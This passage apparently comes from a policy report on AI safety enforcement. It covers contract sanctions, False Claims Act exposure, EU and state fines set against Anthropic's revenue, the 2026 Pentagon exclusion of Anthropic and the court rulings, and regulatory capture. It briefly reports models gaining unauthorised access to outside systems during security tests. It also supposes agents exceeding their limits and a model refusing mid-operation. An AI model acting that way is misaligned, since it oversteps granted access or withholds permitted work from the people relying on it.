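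A company can also lose the chance to win future contracts. Agencies record how well contractors perform, and later buyers read those records. For serious misconduct, an official can debar a company, which generally bars it from new contracts across the executive branch for up to three years. A debarred company can usually continue its existing contracts. Debarment is meant to protect the government rather than punish the company, so a company that has replaced the managers responsible and fixed its controls may avoid it. The government used separate powers over supply-chain risks when it excluded Anthropic in February 2026.

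### When a broken promise becomes a false claim

The most severe financial sanction attached to a federal contract comes from a statute, the False Claims Act. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, from anyone who knowingly submits a false request for payment or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees and other private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. They brought 1,297 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq.

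Breaking a contract is not automatically fraud. Suppose a contractor bills an agency $1 million a month and has promised to report any weakened safeguard. If it forgets once, it has breached the contract. If it hides a change for a year while certifying each month that it has complied, the government could argue that all twelve invoices were false. A court that found the service worthless could award $36 million, three times the total bill. If it found the service worth only 10% less than the government paid, the award would be $3.6 million. Per-invoice penalties would add a few hundred thousand dollars in either case.

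The false statement also has to be material, which depends largely on whether the government would have refused to pay if it had known the truth. The Supreme Court set out this approach in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* in 2016. The Office of Management and Budget's memo on unbiased AI describes compliance as "material to contract eligibility and payment", and according to Mondaq, the wording was deliberate. But the Court also said that such a label doesn't settle the question, and that an agency weakens its case if it knows about a violation and keeps paying. An agency that relies heavily on a model is likely to keep paying even when it knows about a violation.

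Contractors may also have to vouch for things they can't check. Mondaq gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with the clause, although its only agreement with that developer was a set of standard terms it had clicked to accept. The final clause calls for best efforts at due diligence, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists subcontractors' attestations among the ways to show compliance. If a developer gave a contractor a false attestation, the government might be able to pursue the developer directly for causing a false claim, so the contract could give the government some leverage over a developer that never signed it.

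### How contract disputes run

Suppose an agency terminates a contract for cause because the contractor removed a safety filter, and the contractor replies that the filter made no difference. Under an ordinary federal contract, the Contract Disputes Act governs the dispute. The contracting officer issues a written decision, which the contractor can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or challenge in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. Either side can appeal the result to the Federal Circuit.

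If the contractor wins, the termination usually counts as one for convenience, and the government pays accordingly. The agency doesn't have to take the model back. This makes termination less risky for an agency than a ban is for a regulator, since a court can lift a ban and let the model return to the market.

If a dispute arises while the contract is still running, the contractor normally has to keep working while it pursues its claim. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, describes enforcement through such claims as reactive, because the remedy is usually money and may arrive months or years after the disputed event. She mainly discusses developers that object to how the military uses their models, but the same is true when the government is the injured party. It can recover the price of a service, but a judgment years later can't undo the theft of model weights.

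The Defense Department buys much of its newest technology through "other transaction" agreements, which are legally binding but fall outside the main procurement rules. Congress allowed them partly to attract companies that dislike those rules. As Tillipman explains, the Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to these agreements, according to the department's guide. The parties can copy the Act's procedures, choose arbitration or write very little about disputes. If an agreement requires a safety test but doesn't specify what happens when the developer skips it, the department may have little choice but to tolerate the breach or end the agreement.

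Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was of this type. It covered two years of prototype work for up to $200 million. The military also used Anthropic's model, Claude, through a system run by Palantir, so some of the relevant terms may have been in a commercial agreement between Anthropic and Palantir.

Ordinary contracts may also rely more on negotiated terms in the future. The Trump administration has been removing procurement rules that no statute requires, and its proposed rules cover contract terminations, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*. Tillipman argues that each default rule the government removes makes contracts depend more on whatever terms the two sides wrote down.

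### What a regulator can order

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious concern about it. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before ordering these measures, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers during the dialogue to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action.

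Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the act's duties, gave misleading information, refused access to a model or ignored an order under Article 93. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is 15% of turnover, compared with 3% for a large company.

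California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can seek it. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident and not following the company's own framework. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. None of these provisions lets a state official order a model off the market because it is too dangerous. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

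No authority appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of these laws by 19 November 2026. The Commission had been able to impose fines for less than four months, the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and California had sued OpenAI only three days earlier.

### The amounts set against one company's revenue

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 allows these sums to be compared with a developer's finances. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October, amended it on 2 November, and priced its shares on 18 November, the day the US securities regulator declared the registration effective (Anthropic, 2026). Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

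The EU limit depends on the previous year's turnover, so it rises quickly for a company growing this fast. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives the company's total revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined as $5.0 billion. The limit for a fine imposed in 2026 is therefore below $150 million, which is 3% of that three-year total. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, turnover for 2026 will be about $50.2 billion, and a fine in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion.

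In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $184 million a day. At that rate, it would earn each of the maximum amounts in the following time:

| What Anthropic could lose | Maximum | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for one violation in California | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Penalty for a repeat violation in New York | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU fine imposed in 2026 | under $150 million | under 20 hours |
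| The whole two-year defence agreement | $200 million | 26 hours |
| EU fine imposed in 2027 | about $1.5 billion | 8 days |

California's limit applies to each violation, so the total could be much higher. If a court counted fifty late reports as fifty violations, the maximum would be $50 million, which is still less than seven hours of revenue.

The Pentagon would have paid at most $200 million under the defence agreement, and much of any payment would have covered the cost of the work. Losing the agreement would therefore have cost Anthropic less than the table suggests. Fines also look smaller when compared with revenue than with profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, so a $1.5 billion fine would exceed the profit from its best quarter.

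Anthropic could still pay, because it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised another $81.3 billion in its public offering. In 2025, Trout was unsure whether Anthropic could pay a $20 billion liability without new money from investors. It now has that money, but it has also committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

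At the invented detection rate of 25% used earlier, a $1.5 billion fine would justify spending up to $375 million on safety, while a $1 million penalty would justify up to $250,000. The state penalties can seriously affect a company of this size only through something other than the money.

### Why a developer may not believe the threat

A developer also has to consider how likely the government is to impose the penalty. Suppose a regulator has found that a developer filed an incident report late. If the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the regulator would impose a $1.5 billion fine, its expected loss is $15 million. If it thinks there is a 90% chance of a $20 million fine, its expected loss is $18 million, so the smaller fine is the stronger deterrent.

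A government that depends on a model is in a weak position to threaten to stop using it. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tillipman, US commanders relied so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. A department that dependent would find it hard to give up the model over a missed safety test. The government can still cut off a supplier, as Anthropic's exclusion shows, but doing so also harms the government.

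Withdrawing a model from a whole market would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. By the end of September, 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Many of those in Europe would have to find another model, then rebuild and retest their software. Threatening to block only the newest version would be more believable, since customers were managing with the previous one a month earlier. The regulator could also let the model answer questions but forbid it from running programs.

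Litigation can weaken a large fine too. The European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominant position. An EU court annulled the fine in 2022, and the highest EU court rejected the Commission's appeal in 2024. A developer facing a similar dispute over an AI fine might release many new models before the courts finished, and the managers who made the decision might have left by then. Corrective orders can take effect sooner, unless a court suspends them during the appeal.

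### Starting small and escalating

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of sanctions to make enforcement more credible. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion, which is enough for most firms most of the time. If a firm doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a civil penalty, then criminal prosecution, and finally suspension or revocation of the firm's licence. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

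A regulator that punishes every mistake spends its time in court and leads firms that meant to comply to hide information from it, but one that only persuades lets dishonest firms take advantage of it. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that severe sanctions make persuasion work, because the firm knows what will follow if it refuses. Intermediate sanctions matter too, because a regulator that can only close a firm will rarely do so over a late report, and the firm knows this.

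The best evidence on escalation comes from US air pollution rules, under which plants with repeated or serious violations face more scrutiny and larger fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer built a statistical model of how plants respond to this system and estimated that removing the escalation while holding fines constant would raise pollution damage by 164%. This figure comes from simulating an untried system, so it depends on the model being right about how plants plan ahead.

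Workplace safety provides more direct evidence that inspections need penalties behind them. *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?* (Gray and Scholz, 1993) followed several thousand large US manufacturing plants and found that injuries fell by 22% over the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty. In Gujarat, an experiment separate from the one on auditors more than doubled the chance that a factory would be inspected. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports that the extra inspections produced more citations but no increase in costly penalties, and that average pollution didn't fall significantly. These studies support having real sanctions available, but they provide less support for the claim that a regulator should begin with persuasion.

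The EU has most of the steps in the enforcement pyramid, from a structured dialogue to a market ban. A US agency also has many steps, from a cure notice to debarment, but most of them can take very little from a large developer. California can investigate and seek $1 million per violation, but SB 53 gives it no stronger sanction if the company keeps paying.

Because a catastrophe may leave no second chance, an AI regulator would have to escalate sanctions in response to earlier warning signs, such as a skipped test or an ignored alert, and start with stronger sanctions when the possible harm is very large. A developer that leaves an agent running after an alarm might get a formal order the first time and lose permission to run such agents the second time, even if no one was hurt either time.

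### Reputation and lost sales

These amounts are small, but a fine could be only a minor part of the punishment. At the offer price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $11 billion, about seven times the largest EU fine in the table. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That is an average of about $1.7 billion each, so losing one of them could also cost more than a fine.

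There is good evidence that reputation can matter this much, but mainly when a company has harmed the people it does business with. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied British financial firms whose misconduct became public only when a regulator announced the penalty. Reputational damage reduced the firms' share value by almost nine times the fine when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, but they found no such loss when it had hurt third parties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) similarly found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that polluting companies lost only about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them.

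Poor AI safety could harm a developer's customers or other people. A developer that lets an AI agent leak its customers' files should expect to lose customers. If its model helps someone make a weapon, most of the victims will not be its customers, and its customers may stay. A very large disaster would probably still drive customers away, because they would expect governments to restrict the model and might not want to be associated with it.

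Anthropic's offering is weak evidence that investors are not very sensitive to smaller incidents. Nolan reports that the prospectus disclosed that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, yet the shares sold above their expected price range. But the company was also growing extraordinarily fast, and investors may have thought its rivals were no safer. Shareholders who objected would have little power to change anything, because the founders hold 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

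Sales can also reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were violating its usage policies. On nine months' revenue, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Many of the violations may have been fairly harmless, but a developer that screened out all such customers in advance would have given up more money than the EU could fine it.

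Employees may be a stronger source of pressure than customers or investors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that staff, many of whom joined because of its safety mission, might leave if they felt the company wasn't living up to its values. Experienced researchers are hard to replace, and unlike most customers, they can see some of what happens inside the company.

A company's reputation suffers only if people learn what it did. A contracting officer who accepts a corrective plan may get the fault fixed without any other customer hearing about it. California keeps incident reports confidential, but the attorney general's complaint against OpenAI made the alleged number of incidents public. When a penalty is $1 million, the published findings may well harm the developer more than the payment does. A regulator could use this effect by publishing decisions detailed enough for customers to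 compare developers, while leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

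## When the government is both customer and overseer

A government can use its power as a customer to demand fewer safeguards as well as more. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts and won in one but lost in the other.

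### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July it awarded Anthropic the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It also gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

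Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given what a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that legislators had not considered when they wrote the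 existing law. For example, an agency could use a model to combine millions of people's purchases, movements and messages, which its staff could never do by hand.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy with a memo requiring "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Tillipman reports that he allowed 180 days for the change. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this covers technical safeguards, such as trained refusals, as well as contract terms. GSA's March draft clause would have extended a similar requirement to civilian agencies.

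### The ultimatum and the exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second that it was essential.

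Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. In a statement quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, he offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider without disrupting its operations.

Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

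Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two statutes. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives agencies a similar power but defines the risk differently. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

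The two sides were still negotiating. On 2 March Michael wrote a memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its designation letter, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. The California court suspended the measures challenged there on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

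### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor but objected to the measures that went further.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures, and the government could then defend itself by proving that it would have taken them anyway. Lin found much of the evidence in officials' own statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk grew when the company became hostile "through the press". The same restrictions had existed for two years without anyone in the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

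She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply. A reply could have corrected a technical mistake in Michael's memo, which claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Once a model is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Each new version is a separate model that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. In court, the government stopped defending the claim about deployed models and argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes.

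Finally, Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She did not think this included a company that enforced its contract terms in good faith, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

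FASCSA applies to "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that a company can manipulate a product without any bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough for the law to cover Anthropic. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

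Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. The court relied on two incidents. In one, Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which in 2025 was using the ordinary commercial model and later got the problem fixed. The other was a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed a particular military operation. Lin's order gives a different account of the second incident, in which an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor had questioned the use of Claude, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

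| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Whose conduct it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice before exclusion | Required | Not required |

The different statutes explain much of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part, but said that FASCSA did not require one. The courts also disagreed about the government's own motive, and the difference in statutes does not explain that. The majority noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a deal after Anthropic published its views on AI safety. Lin thought the continuing negotiations suggested the opposite, because officials who truly feared sabotage would hardly have been close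 to signing a contract.

The courts also emphasised different facts about how Anthropic could enforce its limits. Lin called the usage policy a "purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system might "fail to engage". Both statements can be true if Lin meant the model the Pentagon was already running, which Anthropic could not change, and Katsas meant the next one, which it could train to refuse more.

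The Pentagon would then have to find the new refusals in testing, which might be difficult if they were rare. The government's worry therefore had some basis, but every developer's models have the same problem. According to Lin, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should have a similar meaning to the words around it, such as "sabotage", and wrote that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Under the majority's reading, according to National Law Review, an online software company that can cut off customers who don't pay might be a supply-chain risk, and so might any developer that can send out updates.

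### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

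The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. This prediction is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies. Steptoe noted on 19 October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

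Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His complaint covers more restrictions than the dispute Lin described, in which Anthropic had kept only the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

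### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's announcement on 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI has published only some of the terms, and Tillipman analyses those.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allows any lawful use and refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After a public backlash, Altman announced amendments on 2 March. One says that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

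| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with applicable laws |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Source of the meaning | Anthropic's usage policy | Laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets |
| Technical control during use | None over a deployed model | Filters and monitoring that OpenAI says it runs |

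The wording matters most in borderline cases. Suppose analysts ask a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and it produces detailed profiles of 200 Americans. The Pentagon could say it did not intend to surveil Americans, so the agreement allowed the request. Under Anthropic's terms, the dispute would be over whether 200 profiles amount to mass surveillance, and the Pentagon's intentions would matter less.

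In both cases, the Pentagon would decide first. Anthropic couldn't see the request and could object only afterwards. OpenAI may have more practical control. It says its models run only in the cloud, where it can update the filters and check whether anyone has crossed its limits. If so, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which couldn't interrupt a deployed model, and signed with OpenAI, which could.

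Tillipman points out that OpenAI's filters might block something that the "any lawful use" term permits, and that the published wording does not establish which prevails. Altman told his staff that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack [technical safeguards] annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

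### Why a buyer may want fewer safeguards

A safeguard that protects other people can make a government department's mission harder. Suppose a safeguard costs a department $30 million a year in refused and delayed tasks, and prevents an expected $100 million of harm. If only a tenth of that harm would fall on the department, it gains $20 million by removing the safeguard, while everyone taken together loses $70 million. Even careful, honest officials might remove it, because they see the refused tasks every day and may never meet the people the safeguard protects.

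A department that wants a developer to drop a safety limit has a conflict of interest if it is also supposed to make the developer safer. It can also threaten exclusion, which is a stronger threat than the contractual sanctions that agencies use against unsafe suppliers. Suppose keeping the limit is worth $500 million to the developer, because it would otherwise lose staff and customers who care about safety. The developer would give up a $200 million contract to keep the limit, but it would probably abandon the limit if exclusion would cost it $2 billion.

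Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", more than the largest EU fine it was likely to face in 2027. The estimate may be too high, since Anthropic produced it for a lawsuit and courts blocked the broadest measures. According to National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit also noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

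Anthropic kept its limits despite the threat, but the threat could still influence other companies. Henderson warned that a contractor in the same position could "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In a brief that Lin cited, 38 people working in AI said the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. A developer might also keep a safeguard but stop describing it in public, which would make the safeguard harder for regulators and customers to assess.

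The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former national security officials, from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and from former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta. Their support suggests that some people with experience running the military do not regard a supplier's limits as an unacceptable danger.

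### The government's case

The government has a good reason not to depend on a supplier that might refuse in the middle of an operation. If a missile defence system uses a model to sort real threats from decoys, a thirty-second refusal could lead to deaths that no later payment would make up for. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. If they did propose this, a commander could reasonably reject it.

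The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold or restrict an important technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. The institute, which filed a brief for the government, also argues that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the president and the public. Voters, who can remove a president, have no vote on Anthropic's usage policy.

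These arguments justify choosing another supplier. Lin accepted this, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. The arguments also support keeping Claude out of weapons that the Pentagon's contractors build, since an unreliable component is just as dangerous when a contractor installs it. They do not justify telling the Treasury to stop using Claude or forbidding a defence contractor to use it in unrelated work. The FASCSA designation is narrower than Trump's and Hegseth's original orders, so it is easier to defend.

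The government's conduct weakens its claim that Claude was dangerous. The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that is particularly good at finding security flaws. The Pentagon might have kept using the models because it needed time to replace a supplier it distrusted, but that would not explain why the White House wanted new projects with the company.

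### Deciding public questions by contract

Tillipman's objection applies to both sides. She argues that "regulation by contract" is an inadequate way to govern domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons or the oversight of intelligence agencies. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and the parties can rewrite it without public debate, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did within days. The government is also usually the first to interpret the terms. She wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions.

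A victory for Anthropic would not settle them either. The Pentagon could still buy a model without such limits from another company, and Anthropic could change its own policy next year. A law against using AI for mass surveillance of Americans would apply whichever model the government used.

The main difficulty is the period before Congress acts. The Fourth Amendment and existing surveillance laws apply whatever a contract says, but Amodei argued that legislators did not write those laws with AI in mind. Until Congress acts, a supplier's limit may be the only specific protection, even if it covers only one model. This is a reason to let developers keep such limits, but not to treat them as a substitute for legislation.

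### Contracts that ask for more safety

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the government could use Claude. Most of the safety targets considered for frontier developers cover other matters, such as preventing the theft of model weights or keeping AI agents within their limits. The Pentagon has good reason to want these, because an enemy could use stolen weights and an army can't rely on an agent that ignores orders. A contract that required better security would serve both the Pentagon's mission and the public, so Anthropic's experience is not evidence that such a contract would fail.

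The conflict returns when safety measures would delay a model or make it less capable. A department may want strong protection for the weights and still resist three more months of testing before it gets a new model. Hegseth wrote in his memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. A department that follows this policy is unlikely to enforce a testing requirement that delays its own purchase.

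The D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA could also affect safeguards unrelated to surveillance or weapons. Suppose a developer finds that its agents sometimes exceed their limits, and trains the next version to stop and ask a person before deleting files. The Pentagon might find this too slow and call it manipulation. The developer could ask for a contract term that permits such changes, but the term might not protect the developer, because the power to designate a supplier comes from the statute. Courts would still have to find the designation reasonable, and no government has yet used the law in this way.

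## How regulators lose independence or competence

A regulator that buys nothing from AI developers doesn't share the Pentagon's reasons for wanting fewer safeguards, but it can still fail. Developers may win it over, a president may use it for other purposes, or its staff may not understand the models well enough to challenge what developers tell them.

### What firms offer and what regulators hide

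A regulator is captured when its decisions shift towards the interests of the firms it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because they can use the state's power for their own benefit. An industry might seek a subsidy, fixed prices or a barrier against new competitors, and can offer politicians votes and money in return. Some of his evidence came from US states' limits on truck weights in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where more farms had trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

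Firms have an advantage over the public in influencing regulators because each firm has more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a weak safety rule saves five developers $60 million each and costs 100 million households $5 each. The households lose $500 million in total, which is more than the $300 million the developers save. But no household will spend a day fighting over $5, while each developer can afford a team of lobbyists to protect its $60 million.

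Stigler's theory also gives a reason to be suspicious when a large developer asks for strict rules, since smaller rivals may be unable to afford to follow them. But it does not explain well why the United States deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, even though most of the protected companies objected.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) models a legislature that relies on an agency to find out whether a firm has low costs. The agency sometimes finds proof. It can't forge proof, but it can hide what it finds and claim to have learned nothing, which lets the firm keep charging as if its costs were high.

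The same reasoning applies to evidence that an AI model is dangerous. If hiding the evidence is worth R to the developer, and each dollar the developer gives up is worth k dollars to the official, the official reports the evidence when the reward for doing so, W, is large enough:

**W ≥ kR**

The developer can influence an official without offering a bribe. Laffont and Tirole mention future jobs, friendships, help from elected politicians, and not criticising the agency in public. These are inefficient ways to reward someone, so k may be small, but R can be enormous. If a finding of danger would delay a release by six months and cost the developer $600 million, then even with k at 1% the official would need a reward of $6 million to report the danger, which is more than any civil service pays.

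The legislature can reduce R, the necessary reward, by giving the agency less discretion. Suppose it makes every new model wait at least three months, and six if the agency finds the model dangerous. Hiding the evidence then saves the developer only three months, or $300 million, and R falls to $3 million. But this also delays safe models. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature accepts a similar loss of efficiency to make concealment less valuable.

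Evidence on whether officials go easy on future employers is mixed. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who left for firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally won tougher penalties while at the agency, perhaps to show their skill. An AI regulator will have to recruit from developers to get the expertise it needs, so a long ban on staff returning to them might do more harm than good.

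### The Atomic Energy Commission

A legislature can also create a conflict of interest by giving a regulator competing duties. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the US Atomic Energy Commission to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. Strict safety requirements could discourage electricity companies from building the reactors the commission was trying to promote.

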